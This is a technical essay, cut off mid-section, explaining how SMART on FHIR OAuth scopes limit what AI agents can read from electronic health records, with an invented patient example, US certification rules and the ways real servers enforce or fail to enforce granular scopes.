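# SMART on FHIR authorisation scopes as least-privilege access for AI agents, and the parts of clinical consent they cannot express

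## What are FHIR, OAuth and SMART, and how does an AI agent use them?

SMART on FHIR is a standard by which an application obtains limited permission to read or change a patient's electronic health record. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), from the standards body HL7, defines a format for health records and a web interface for reading and writing them. OAuth 2.0 is the general web protocol behind many "connect your account" screens. It lets a person give one service access to data on another without handing over a password. SMART defines how to use OAuth to control access to FHIR records. Its permissions are short strings called scopes. For example, the scope `patient/Observation.rs` lets an application read and search one patient's observations, such as laboratory results and blood pressures.

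Most applications that connect this way are fixed programs, such as one that charts blood pressures or lists medicines. Programs built on large language models now use FHIR and OAuth too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could link ChatGPT to Epic, a widely used record system, so that clinicians could ask questions about a patient in ordinary language (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026).

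### What a FHIR record looks like

FHIR divides a record into units called resources. Each resource has a type, which determines the fields it can contain, and most resources refer to others. A laboratory result, for example, refers to the patient it concerns and often to the hospital visit that produced it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models answer questions from FHIR records, describes this structure as a graph, in contrast to the flat tables of an ordinary database. A program may have to follow several references to answer one question.

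Diagnoses belong in the Condition type and measurements in the Observation type, though HL7 acknowledges some overlap. For example, a patient's answer to a question about illicit drugs could in principle go into a medication resource, but most systems would store it as an Observation. Data from older messaging systems may not include enough information to distinguish a diagnosis or an allergy from a laboratory result.

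The examples from here on use one invented record, for Patient 123, a woman who sees a primary care doctor about her blood pressure. A Patient resource holds her name and date of birth, and seven other resources refer to it.

| Item | Resource type | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Condition | A diagnosis of high blood pressure |
| HIV infection | Condition | A diagnosis |
| Antiretroviral prescription | MedicationRequest | A daily tablet that suppresses HIV |
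| Viral-load result | Observation | The amount of HIV in a blood sample |
| Buprenorphine prescription | MedicationRequest | A medicine for opioid dependence, which doctors also prescribe for pain |
| Penicillin allergy | AllergyIntolerance | The substance and the reaction |
| Clinic note | DocumentReference | Free text from a blood-pressure visit, which also mentions her HIV care and her buprenorphine |

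To fetch her laboratory results, a program sends the server a web address with the search terms at the end:

```
GET https://ehr.example/fhir/Observation?patient=123&category=laboratory
```

The server replies with a Bundle, a container for the matching resources. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "searchset",
  "entry": [{
    "resource": {
      "resourceType": "Observation",
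      "status": "final",
      "code": {"text": "HIV-1 viral load"},
      "subject": {"reference": "Patient/123"},
      "valueQuantity": {"value": 35, "unit": "copies/mL"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The request is for laboratory results and does not mention HIV, but this patient's only laboratory result is a viral load. Oracle's *Get a list of observations*, part of the documentation for a commercial record system, shows a request of the same form. Oracle's server also requires a search by patient to include a category or a code, so a program cannot request all of a patient's observations using only the patient's identifier.

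### From sign-in to access token

Before OAuth, a person who wanted an outside application to use their data usually had to give it their password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists what was wrong with that. The application got far more access than it needed, the person could not limit how long the access lasted or which data it covered, and the only way to cut off one application was to change the password, which cut off all the others as well. OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential, the access token, and divides the work among four parties:

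- The user approves the access. Hardt's term is "resource owner", although in a hospital the person who signs in is often a clinician and not the patient.
- The application, or "client", wants the data.
- The authorisation server checks who the user is, decides whether to grant the request and issues the token.
- The resource server stores the data and releases them to an application that presents a valid token. In SMART this is the FHIR server.

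Suppose that the doctor has Patient 123's chart open and clicks on a blood-pressure application. The hospital has already registered the application and given it an identifier. HL7's *SMART App Launch* sets out what happens next:

1. The record system opens the application's web address in a browser. It passes along the address of the FHIR server and a code that stands for the doctor's current session.
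2. The application downloads a small configuration file from the FHIR server, which gives the address of the authorisation server.
3. The application sends the browser to the authorisation server with a request for scopes, here `patient/Patient.rs patient/Observation.rs`. The request also contains a fingerprint of a secret that the application has just generated.
4. The authorisation server applies the hospital's policy and may ask the doctor to approve. If the answer is yes, it sends the browser back to the application with an authorisation code, which usually expires within about a minute.
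5. The application exchanges the code for an access token. It sends the secret itself this time, and the server compares it with the fingerprint, so a thief who had intercepted the code could not use it. Along with the token come its lifetime, the scopes that the server actually granted (they can differ from the ones requested) and the identifier of the patient, 123.
6. The application sends its FHIR searches with the token attached. The FHIR server checks that the token has not expired and that its scopes cover the requested resource, and then returns the data.

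The doctor sees the blood-pressure chart. The application could use the same token to fetch the viral load, because a viral load is also an Observation.

HL7 leaves the format of the access token to the organisation that issues it. Google Cloud's *Connect to applications using SMART on FHIR* shows a decoded sample, which names the issuer, the user (a doctor), one patient and the granted scopes, in the older version 1 syntax. When a search touches many resources, Google's server checks each one against the token. The sample's issue and expiry dates are a year apart, but HL7 recommends a lifetime of no more than an hour. After that, an application can use a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new access token with the same scopes or fewer. Some applications may keep doing this when the user is no longer online.

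SMART passes on some or all of the permissions a user already has. The hospital's own system, not SMART, defines what a doctor may see. All the checks in the sequence happen before the data leave the server.

### How an agent differs from a fixed application

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own sequence of actions. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a review of agents' medical uses, describes a system that plans towards a goal, uses tools, and adapts its next step to the results it gets. A blood-pressure application, by contrast, sends the same developer-written queries for every patient, so a hospital's security team can read them before approving it.

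Nobody writes an agent's queries in advance. OpenAI suggests that clinicians ask, for example, "What has changed since this patient's last visit?" The question doesn't specify a resource type, and a good answer could draw on nearly any of them, so the model has to choose where to look. A fixed application can display the free text of Patient 123's clinic note, but a language model can also read the note and use a fact from it to choose its next search.

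Real records are so large that an agent has to select from them. In the de-identified hospital data that Lee and colleagues used, a patient had about 9,000 resources on average, and a whole record came to about 3 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), more than the models of 2025 could process at once. Four-fifths of the study's questions needed two resources or fewer, while the rest needed about 70 on average. The wording of a question did not show which kind it was, because the same question could require far more data for one patient than for another. Some of the agents wrote their own FHIR queries, with filters for codes and dates, while others used a simpler tool that fetched every resource of a chosen type for a patient. Writing queries can be much more selective, but only if the model can use the query language and the codes well.

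In either case, the model only produces text. The developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and some arguments, and the model writes the name of a tool and the values for its arguments. Ordinary software around the model then sends the FHIR request, normally with an access token, and adds the reply to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Developers can build these tools separately for each product or use a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a "host" is the AI application and a "server" is a program that offers it tools and data. (The specification also calls such data "resources"; here the word always means FHIR resources.) In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through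 LLMs*, Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar (2025) built an agent on an existing open-source MCP server for FHIR and tried it on synthetic patients. The agent could fetch conditions, prescriptions, observations and procedures through that server, whereas earlier systems had relied on hard-coded requests. Since the July 2026 version of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request over the web carries the tool's name in its header, so a gateway between the model and the record can use the name to allow or refuse the call.

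Suppliers of record systems are adopting MCP. athenahealth now lets patients connect their official records to Anthropic's Claude through an MCP server, according to *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic's Claude* (Pennic, 2026). Epic intends to accept MCP connections from outside agents in 2027, according to *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026), a report from an industry conference panel. On the same panel, Brendan Keeler, a specialist in connecting health systems, said that "MCP is just an API", meaning that an agent can use only the functions the record system exposes. If SMART protects the FHIR server behind an MCP tool, the server still receives a query and a token and applies the same permission check as before.

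### What one agent could read

PhysicianBench shows this kind of access in detail. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, turned 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into tasks for an agent, such as choosing a treatment or working out the cause of an abnormal test. Each task came with a FHIR server holding one patient's de-identified record. The agent had 14 tools. Nine of them searched the record, four created prescriptions, test orders or referrals, appointments and messages, and one saved files. Applied to Patient 123, the nine search tools would return the following:

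| Search tool | What it covers | Items from Patient 123's record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographics | Name and date of birth |
| Condition | The problem list | Hypertension, HIV infection |
| Observation (laboratory) | Test results | Viral load |
| Observation (vital signs) | Blood pressure, pulse and so on | None of the seven |
| Observation (social history) | Smoking, alcohol, occupation | None |
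| MedicationRequest | Prescriptions | Antiretroviral, buprenorphine |
| Procedure | Operations and other procedures | None |
| DocumentReference | Clinical notes | Clinic note |
| ServiceRequest | Tests and referrals on order | None |

Only the penicillin allergy is missing, because the agent had no tool for the type AllergyIntolerance. An agent without that tool can still see allergies recorded under other types. In a run that Liu and colleagues reproduce, an allergy to anti-inflammatory drugs appeared in the patient's list of Conditions.

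In that run, the agent had to review the treatment of a woman whose adrenal glands produced too little hormone. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, began with six searches, for demographics, diagnoses, active prescriptions, laboratory results, vital signs and social history. They returned 150 entries, including her former occupation. It then requested a longer list of diagnoses and individual tests by code. When four searches for related diagnoses and one for a hormone test found nothing, it turned to the clinical notes. Each step depended on the results of earlier ones, not on a sequence written by a developer.

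Liu and colleagues had encouraged this behaviour with standing instructions to be thorough and to retrieve all relevant data before writing an assessment. The tasks took 27 tool calls on average, but with the same tools and patients, Claude Opus 4.7 made about 16 calls per task and GPT-5.5 about 42. GPT-5.5 also did best of the twelve models in these tests from spring 2026, completing 46% of the tasks, and Liu and colleagues suspect that its deeper searching was part of the reason. If they are right, a hospital that wants good answers has some reason to let an agent read widely.

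### Least privilege and minimum necessary

Two principles favour narrower access. Least privilege, a principle from computer security, is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. The minimum necessary standard in HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, limits many uses and disclosures of health information to what their purpose requires. Disclosures for treatment are exempt, so the standard does not restrict what one doctor may send another for Patient 123's care.

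HL7 recommends, but does not require, that SMART applications request only the "minimum necessary" scopes. It borrows the phrase from law and explains it as the fewest categories of data for the shortest time. Hospitals can also set their own limits. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes an Epic connection that is read-only, covers only the FHIR resources the hospital has approved, and gives no access to charts that the signed-in clinician cannot open.

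Limiting what a fixed application may fetch does much to protect patient data, because its developer has also decided what it does with that data. A blood-pressure chart that receives a viral load by accident will not plot it. An agent, however, might infer a diagnosis from a prescription, combine it with information from another record, or mention it in a message to someone else. This raises the question of whether limiting what an agent may fetch also limits what it can infer, combine or disclose.

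## How does a SMART scope decide what an application may read?

A scope can restrict an agent only by making the server withhold data. A FHIR server may return a resource if at least one scope in the access token covers it and the hospital's own permissions also allow it.

### The parts of a scope

A scope has up to four parts. In the example below they are the level (`patient`), the resource type (`Observation`), the permitted actions (`rs`) and an optional search condition:

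```
patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory
```

This scope lets an application read and search one patient's laboratory results. The web address identifies the list that the code `laboratory` comes from. Later examples shorten the condition to `category=laboratory`.

HL7 defines three levels:

- `patient/` covers the record of a single patient.
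- `user/` covers every record that the signed-in user may open. If a doctor approves `user/Observation.rs`, the application can read the observations of all the patients whose records that doctor can see.
- `system/` is for programs that run without a user, such as a service that watches all new laboratory results and raises alerts. The hospital decides in advance what each such program may reach.

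The resource type can be any FHIR type, or an asterisk for all of them, as in `patient/*.rs`.

The letters stand for create, read, update, delete and search. "Read" means fetching one resource by its identifier, and "search" means requesting all the resources that match some terms. An application with only `patient/Observation.r` could fetch an observation if it already had the identifier, but could not request a list. Permission to write does not include permission to read. A blood-pressure cuff with `patient/Observation.c` can add measurements without being able to see any. The same scope would also let it add every other kind of observation.

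The search condition uses the same parameters as an ordinary FHIR search. It selects whole resources, not individual fields, so an application that needs only a patient's name also receives the date of birth and everything else in the Patient resource. Mandel sketched a possible syntax for single-field permissions, `patient/Patient.r{{name}}`, in *FHIR AuthZ Meetup*, but the standard does not include it.

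### Why version 2 made scopes finer

Version 1 had only the levels `patient` and `user`, the actions `read` and `write`, and no search conditions. HL7 left each record system to decide which operations those two words allowed. Version 2 gives them a fixed translation, so that servers can go on accepting the older scopes:

| Version 1 | Version 2 | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| `.read` | `.rs` | Read and search |
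| `.write` | `.cud` | Create, update and delete |
| `.*` | `.cruds` | All five |

HL7 requires the letters to appear in the order c-r-u-d-s so that a server doesn't pick the letters r and d out of the old word `read` and grant permission to delete.

The search conditions came from a longer argument. Sinn (2018), in *Scope support for profile granularity*, asked how a patient could let an application see blood tests but not mental-health assessments when a server stored both as Observations. Josh Mandel, one of SMART's designers, replied that the scope language could not do this. Isaac Vetter of Epic, which supplies record systems, said health systems wanted finer scopes before adopting cloud-based applications. An application that needed only a patient's weight could read HIV results under the same permission, which Vetter said "seems crazy to a CISO" (a hospital's chief information security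 officer).

Michele Mottini, of the software company CareEvolution, wanted fewer scopes because most patients would not read a long list, let alone understand it. Mottini preferred to protect HIV results by restricting which users could see them, as CareEvolution's system already did. Jenni Syed, of the supplier Cerner, pointed out that this does not help a patient who opens a weight tracker. The patient is entitled to see her own laboratory results, so user permissions do not stop the tracker from reading them. Without finer scopes, she could only trust the tracker not to. Version 2 introduced the finer scopes Syed favoured.

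Developers considered several designs. Mandel suggested tying scopes to FHIR profiles, formal descriptions of a particular use of a resource type, but Vetter feared that profiles would multiply. Health Intersections' *#FHIR DevDays* (2019) records a plan to put a category's name into the scope, as in `patient/Observation:lab.read`. John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security group, had proposed reusing FHIR's search parameters, and version 2 adopted this approach. The change drew on Argonaut, an implementers' project, according to HL7's *FHIR 30588*. The registry page *Package Versions* dates version 2.0.0 to November 2021.

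Search parameters can make scopes very long. In *Granular scopes*, a design discussion opened by Mandel (2020), Syed described developers who needed so many codes to find three basic laboratory tests that their searches exceeded the maximum length of a web address. A scope that listed the same codes would exceed the same limit, because an application normally sends its scopes in a web address too. Syed preferred to keep scopes broad and record consent for individual tests elsewhere, a position that also appears in *Granular Scope Approve / Deny Reporting* (2020).

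### Launch context selects the patient

Nothing in `patient/Observation.rs` identifies Patient 123. The string is the same for every patient, and HL7 describes scopes as being about "what and not who". The patient's identity comes from the launch context, a set of facts about the session that the authorisation server sends along with the access token:

```
{
  "access_token": "secret-xyz",
  "scope": "patient/Observation.rs",
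  "patient": "123"
}
```

If the doctor starts the application from an open chart, the record system names that chart's patient. An application that starts on its own can request the scope `launch/patient`, and the server then prompts the user to choose a patient. Either way, the token works for that patient only. Other developers replying to Langley (2021), *Patient vs User Scope*, confirmed that the server should refuse a request for anyone else, and that tokens obtained by refreshing stay tied to the same patient.

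*Tokens and Compartments*, Firely's documentation for its commercial FHIR server, describes how this works. When an application searches for observations with a certain code, the server first checks that the scopes allow the application to read Observations. It then adds a condition to the search so that only observations with Patient 123 as their subject or performer can match. Because "performer" counts, a temperature that she took from her child could fall inside her record. The server adds no such condition for types that do not belong to a patient, such as Organization. Other servers may set the boundary differently, since Mandel told Langley that they are free to include data that a patient's record links to.

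User-level scopes have no such boundary. Firely warns that a request under such a scope returns every matching resource, and advises hospitals to add their own restrictions. The difference also affects what an application may write. When a developer asked whether an application could move an allergy from one patient's record to another's, Mandel answered that a patient-level scope should not allow it, but a user-level scope should if the user may change both records.

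Launch context can include other facts, such as the current hospital visit. HL7 limits patient-level scopes to the patient in context but specifies no similar limit for the visit, so an application opened during a blood-pressure appointment can still read results from years before.

The name of the launch parameter `intent` is misleading, because the parameter has no effect on the token. A record system might send `reconcile-medications` to make an application open on its medicines screen. HL7 does not standardise the values, and an application that does not recognise one should show its default screen. If a doctor opens an agent with the intent `review-blood-pressure` and the scope `patient/*.rs`, the agent can still fetch the patient's HIV diagnosis.

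### How the server combines scopes and permissions

For an application with patient-level scopes, the resources that the server may return are:

```
(S1 ∪ S2 ∪ ... ∪ Sn) ∩ P ∩ U
```

Each S is the set of resources that one granted scope covers for the requested action. P is the selected patient's record, and U is the set of resources that the hospital's underlying permissions allow. A resource must be in at least one S, and in both P and U. For user-level scopes, P does not apply.

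Scopes combine by union, so adding one never reduces access. If a token contains both `patient/Observation.rs` and `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`, the narrower scope has no effect because the broader one already covers every observation. A hospital can narrow access only by removing a scope or adding a condition to an existing one.

A condition in one scope also does not limit what another scope allows. In *Patient group scopes*, Schwertner (2021) wanted a program to read certain test results for the members of a study group. One scope limited the Patient resources to the group, and another limited the Observations to the chosen tests. Read literally, the two scopes gave access to the group's Patient resources and to those test results for every patient the user could see.

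The underlying permissions, U, are the hospital's own rules about who may see what. In *Resolving FHIR-32251*, Mandel (2021) distinguished them from scopes, which describe what a user shares with an application (the "delegation story") but don't fully describe what the server allows.

HL7 has no standard for these permissions. Health Intersections reports that suppliers had little interest in one because it would affect the design of their systems too deeply and be too hard to perfect. As a result, two hospitals can grant an agent the same scope for similar patients and release different data. The scope shows the most data that could be released, but not what a particular hospital will withhold.

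### Other routes to the same data

FHIR offers several ways to reach a resource, and a server has to apply the scopes to all of them. At a 2020 testing event for the new scopes (Canessa, 2020, *September 2020 Connectathon*), Chuck Feltner asked whether a condition such as `category=laboratory` applied only to searches. If so, an application could fetch any other observation by its identifier. Mandel replied that the condition was an overall policy and limited reads too.

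Feltner noted that this made requests harder for the server to check. With `patient/Observation.rs`, a server can usually tell from the request alone whether to allow it. If the scope covers only laboratory observations and the application requests observation 3, the server has to look up that observation and check its category. Mandel suggested treating such a read as a search for a resource with that identifier and the required category. Mottini added that an application could also request a Patient resource with all its observations attached, or fetch a whole record with the `$everything` operation, and the server would have to filter those replies as well.

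A search can reveal a fact without returning the resource that contains it. Suppose an application may read only Patient resources, and it searches for Patient 123 only if an HIV diagnosis refers to her. If the server returns her Patient resource, the application has learned the diagnosis. HL7's *FHIR Security* therefore tells developers to check permission for every resource such a search touches. Firely's server refuses a search that passes through a linked resource type the application may not read.

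Operations such as `$everything` have no standard scopes of their own. In *FHIR AuthZ Meetup*, Mandel advised defining custom scopes for now. The draft *SMART Permission Tickets* also leaves operations out.

### What the application requests, receives and sees

The server can grant narrower or broader scopes than the application requests. In HL7's example, an application asks for full access to a patient's allergies. The server might grant permission only to read them, grant nothing, or grant more, such as permission to read everything in the patient's record. A developer who requests narrow scopes, as advised, can therefore still receive a broad token.

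When a server does not grant a requested scope, the first sign may be an error. In *smart launch successful but patient read scope not granted*, a post on Oracle's forum, a developer describes requesting `patient/*.read` in a test system. The sign-in succeeded and the application received a token, but the server had dropped that scope from the granted list. The server then refused the application's request for the Patient resource. HL7 advises applications to check the granted scopes before they start.

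An application that requests the wildcard scope `patient/*.rs` is asking for every type of data that the server offers now or will offer in future. In HL7's example, a server holds only demographics when the patient gives permission and later adds genetic data, which the original permission also covers. In 2020 Syed said that Cerner had not implemented wildcards because it found such a permission hard to describe to patients. Without wildcards, an application has to name each type of data, but its access can still grow. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` would also cover any new kind of observation that the hospital began to store.

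Finally, the data that arrive may be incomplete. A server can reply to a search with a normal success code and leave out the results that the underlying permissions forbid. *FHIR Security* describes four ways to deny access, which reveal different amounts:

| Server's reply | What the application can conclude |
|---|---|
| Success, with an empty Bundle | Nothing, because a patient with no such data would produce the same reply |
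| 404 Not Found | The sign-in worked, but the resource may or may not exist |
| 403 Forbidden | The application or its user lacks permission |
| 401 Unauthorized | The sign-in failed |

Developers disagree about whether a server should return a 403 error or an empty reply when an application requests the wrong patient's data. When Ganshin (2021) asked about this in *security questions*, one participant called a 403 more honest, since an application could mistake an empty reply for an absence of data. Mottini objected that a 403 would reveal that hidden data existed. Mandel said that SMART permits both, as long as the server returns no more than the scopes allow.

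Telling an agent that data has been withheld carries different risks from hiding the omission. If a server hides Patient 123's HIV diagnosis and returns only her hypertension, a language model may report that she has no other conditions. An empty reply can also lead an agent to search elsewhere, as when the PhysicianBench agent turned to the clinical notes. Some servers give a general warning instead. Mandel mentioned that Epic's server adds a note to most search replies saying they may be incomplete.

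### Patient 123 under three scopes

The table shows what each of three scopes would release from the invented record, if the hospital's underlying permissions allow everything.

| Item | `patient/*.rs` | `patient/Observation.rs` | `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | Yes | No | No |
| Hypertension | Yes | No | No |
| HIV infection | Yes | No | No |
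| Antiretroviral prescription | Yes | No | No |
| Viral-load result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buprenorphine prescription | Yes | No | No |
| Penicillin allergy | Yes | No | No |
| Clinic note | Yes | No | No |

Narrowing the scope from the wildcard to `patient/Observation.rs` removes seven of the eight items, including both prescriptions and the note. Adding the laboratory condition removes nothing more, because her only observation, the viral load, is a laboratory result. HL7's *Observation Category Codes* (2024) includes virology in the laboratory category.

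If the record also held a blood-pressure reading, `patient/Observation.rs` would release it and the laboratory scope would not. A scope limited to `category=vital-signs` would suit the blood-pressure application better, because it would release the reading and withhold the viral load. A scope limited to the code for blood pressure would also withhold her weight and pulse.

Granular scopes work well here because the data the application needs and the data the patient might want to hide belong to different categories. That will not always be so, because HL7's ten categories mostly reflect how an observation was made, for example by laboratory test, scan, questionnaire or physical examination. None of the categories corresponds to a sensitive subject such as HIV or drug use. If an agent needs her kidney function and its scope covers all laboratory results, it will also get her HIV viral load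 unless the hospital lists the permitted tests by code or withholds HIV results through its own permissions.

The union rule applies here too. If the agent also needs to read her prescriptions and the hospital adds `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, the server will release those for antiretrovirals and buprenorphine, regardless of the conditions in the Observation scope.

### Search features that remain experimental

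FHIR's search language is much richer than a test for one category or code. HL7 worries that servers would struggle to support all of it consistently and at reasonable speed, so it classes three features as experimental in scopes, even where a server supports them:

- Search modifiers change how a parameter works. In `Observation.rs?code:in=...`, the modifier `:in` matches any code on a published list, such as a list of diabetes tests, so the scope need not spell out every code.
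- Chained parameters test a linked resource. `Observation.rs?patient.birthdate=1990` covers observations of patients born in 1990.
- The `_filter` parameter accepts whole logical expressions. As HL7 defines it, these can combine tests with "and", "or" and "not", so a scope could in principle cover all observations except those with a certain code.

These features would have solved Schwertner's problem. Mandel wrote a scope that used a modifier and a chained parameter to select the chosen tests for members of the study group only, but did not expect servers to enforce anything so complex on the fly. Alexander Zautke, who worked on Firely's server, thought it could enforce this one. But Zautke expected developers to want more, such as a check that each patient in the group had a valid consent on file, and thought scopes would not work for such requirements. Mandel suspected that servers would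 instead handle such rules in their own permission systems, in a language that might look quite different from scopes.

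## How narrow are the scopes that health record servers support?

The SMART specification lets a scope include almost any FHIR search condition, but servers need not accept them all. US certification rules require servers to accept conditions on only one search parameter, `category`, and for only two resource types, Condition and Observation, though some servers accept many more search conditions.

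### What US certification requires

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record systems. Developers can choose not to take part, but several federal programmes require their participants to use certified software. The requirement for granular scopes comes from a rule called HTI-1, which ONC published in January 2024. ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)*, a guide for developers, lists the categories that a certified server must support:

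- For Condition, they are encounter diagnoses, problem-list items and health concerns.
- For Observation, they are laboratory results, vital signs, social history, surveys, clinical tests and social determinants of health (such as housing).

HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets out how American systems should use FHIR, requires a scope for eight of these nine categories. It has no category for clinical tests, so ONC suggests using the code for procedures. The guide also requires ordinary scopes, such as `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, for 24 whole resource types. ONC does not require servers to support wildcard scopes for patients and users.

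For 22 of the 24 types, the guide doesn't require servers to support any scope narrower than the whole type. An agent that needs to check whether Patient 123 takes any blood-pressure tablets will also receive her antiretroviral and buprenorphine prescriptions. The Condition categories may not separate her diagnoses either. They mostly reflect where a clinician recorded a condition, and her doctor could easily have put both hypertension and HIV on the problem list.

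These rules apply to servers, so they do not require developers to follow HL7's advice to keep requests narrow. A server must let users approve some of the requested scopes and refuse others, but HL7 warns that people often choose "select all" when they can, which makes the developer's original request very important.

Certification also requires servers to be able to issue refresh tokens that keep an application's access going for at least three months, provided the application can store them securely. ONC lets hospitals choose shorter periods, and patients must be able to refuse continuing access. Without such limits, an agent with a narrow scope could keep collecting new results within that scope for months.

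### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Federal action in 2025 and 2026 delayed the scope requirement by two months but does not appear to have changed it. HTI-1 gave developers until 1 January 2026 to update their software. A lapse in government funding made ONC's testing tools unavailable for six weeks, and ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) in effect moved the deadline to 28 February. In June 2026 the regulation, as published in eCFR's *§ 170.215 Application Programming Interface Standards*, still required SMART version 2.0.0. Version 1 had expired as a certification standard at the start of the year.

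A larger rule, HTI-5, followed in October 2026. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists 34 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. The criterion containing the scope requirements is not among them, and it has no heading in the contents list of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). ONC removed only 14 criteria, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The proposal would have ended certification of access controls and audit logs, but ONC kept its basic privacy and security requirements. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

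ONC postponed decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The information-blocking rules restrict practices that interfere with access to electronic health data, and hospitals must follow them when reviewing outside applications. A hospital may therefore not be free to refuse an application's request simply because it would prefer a narrower one.

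The current criterion covers only reading. ONC wants future requirements to go further, and it mentions MCP as a newer standard that developers could combine with FHIR.

### What individual servers accept

Oracle Health has announced only the granular scopes that federal rules require. In *Support for new SMART App Launch v2.0.0 features*, Hong (2025) said in January that these scopes would arrive later that year, for the HTI-1 categories of Condition and Observation. In Oracle's design, the patient decides whether to narrow a scope. For example, if an application requests `patient/Condition.rs`, the patient can limit it to health concerns. Oracle treated all existing applications as version 1, so their developers have to register them again to use the new features.

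When Hong wrote, Oracle already supported version 2's separate permissions for each action, but not its search conditions. A general statement of support for version 2, such as the one in Medplum's *SMART Scopes*, therefore does not show which conditions a server will enforce. Firely's *Introduction to SMART on FHIR* describes full support for both versions. Version 1, which cannot express search conditions, also remains in use, and Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes* lists scopes in that format.

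InterSystems goes well beyond `category`. Since its 2026.1 release, its server has accepted ordinary FHIR search conditions in scopes. Frankel, in *New SMART on FHIR v2 Scopes*, ran the same requests with and without scopes:

| Request | Scopes applied | Resources without scopes | Resources with scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for observations | Laboratory observations | 793 | 385 |
| `$everything` | Patient and laboratory observations | 171 | 35 |

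The granular condition accounts for only part of the second reduction, because the scopes also left out whole resource types, including prescriptions, immunisations and insurance claims. The broader `user/Observation.rs` would have excluded those too. The first row better measures the condition's own effect, a cut of about half.

According to Health Samurai's *SMART*, the company's Aidbox server also accepts most search parameters in scopes, and applies them to changes as well as reads. Before an application can update a resource, both the stored version and the new one must match the scope, so the application cannot move a resource into or out of that scope.

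However, Aidbox does not allow search conditions in system-level scopes, although HL7's US guide requires servers that offer system-level access to support the category scopes at that level too. On Aidbox, an agent that checks laboratory results overnight would need a scope for all observations. The hospital would have to set any narrower limit in the server's own access policies.

Public evidence about how Epic handles granular scopes is older. Mandel (2021), in *SMARTv2 Epic Endpoint*, requested `patient/Observation.rs` from an Epic test server before version 2 was final. The server granted permission to create vital signs, which Mandel had not requested, and no permission to search. Searches for vital signs worked anyway. Mandel suspected that the server was ignoring the request and granting the scopes in the application's registration, but had no explanation for the successful searches.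 Epic may well have fixed this since, and HTI-1's requirements came three years later. Still, a hospital cannot rely on the scopes listed in a token without testing what the server returns.

### How a narrow scope can fail

Scopes sometimes fail because of how a server is configured. Aidbox enforces them only if the access token contains an `atv` field with the value 2. It adds this field to the tokens it issues to SMART applications, but a hospital that uses an outside sign-in service must set that service to add it. If the field is missing, Aidbox still accepts the token and, in Health Samurai's words, "the scopes restrict nothing". Only the hospital's access policies then protect the data. Those policies deny access by default, so an application can reach only what the hospital has allowed.

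A server may also ignore a condition it cannot apply. Frankel reports that InterSystems' server rejects some unsuitable parameters in scopes and ignores others, such as `_include`, which adds linked resources to a search. Ignoring `_include` does not widen a scope, but if a server ignored a condition that limited observations to the past year, the application could read all of them. Aidbox takes a safer approach and rejects the whole token if a scope breaks its rules.

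Category scopes depend on correct labels. Certified systems must use the standard codes for data they create, but ONC does not require developers to convert older records or records from other systems. If Patient 123's viral load result came from another hospital without a category, the server would withhold it from an agent whose scope covered only laboratory results. An agent helping with her HIV treatment might then conclude that nobody had tested her.

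Labels can also lead a hospital to release more than it intends. A resource can have several categories, and HL7 specifies that a scope covers the resource if it matches any one of them. Suppose the answers to a questionnaire about drug use have the categories "survey" and "social history". A hospital that withholds the social-history scope to protect those answers will still release them to an agent with the survey scope.

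The web addresses that identify lists of codes are not always consistent. Oracle's example and HL7's guide use different addresses for health concerns. The guide's address for social history also differs in form from those of the other observation categories, apparently because of a misprint. A server that compares addresses exactly would find no match and return nothing.

When a search uses `_include`, or an application calls `$everything`, the server has to check each type of resource in the reply. InterSystems lets an administrator choose whether the server silently removes forbidden resources or refuses the whole request.

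An application can also put several requests into one batch. HL7 has not defined separate scopes for batches and tells servers to check each request inside them. In Health Samurai's example, a token allows access to patient and observation records, and a batch requests a patient record and some hospital visits. Aidbox returns the patient record and refuses the visits, but the overall reply has a success code. A server that checked only the batch would release the visits too.

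FHIR servers can keep earlier versions of a resource, which are harder to filter than the current one. An application can request one version or all of them, but InterSystems does not yet support either request under granular scopes. Filtering is difficult partly because a resource's category can change. For example, a nurse might file the drug-use questionnaire under vital signs by mistake and then correct the category. An agent with a vital-signs scope could not read the current version, but if the server checks each old version by its own label, the agent could still read the answers in the first one.

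### Clinical notes

A scope for clinical notes can undo several narrow scopes even when the server enforces all of them correctly. Suppose that the hospital gives a blood-pressure agent these three:

```
patient/Patient.rs
patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
patient/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs
```

The agent can read Patient 123's name, date of birth, penicillin allergy and any blood-pressure readings, but not her HIV diagnosis, viral load or either prescription.

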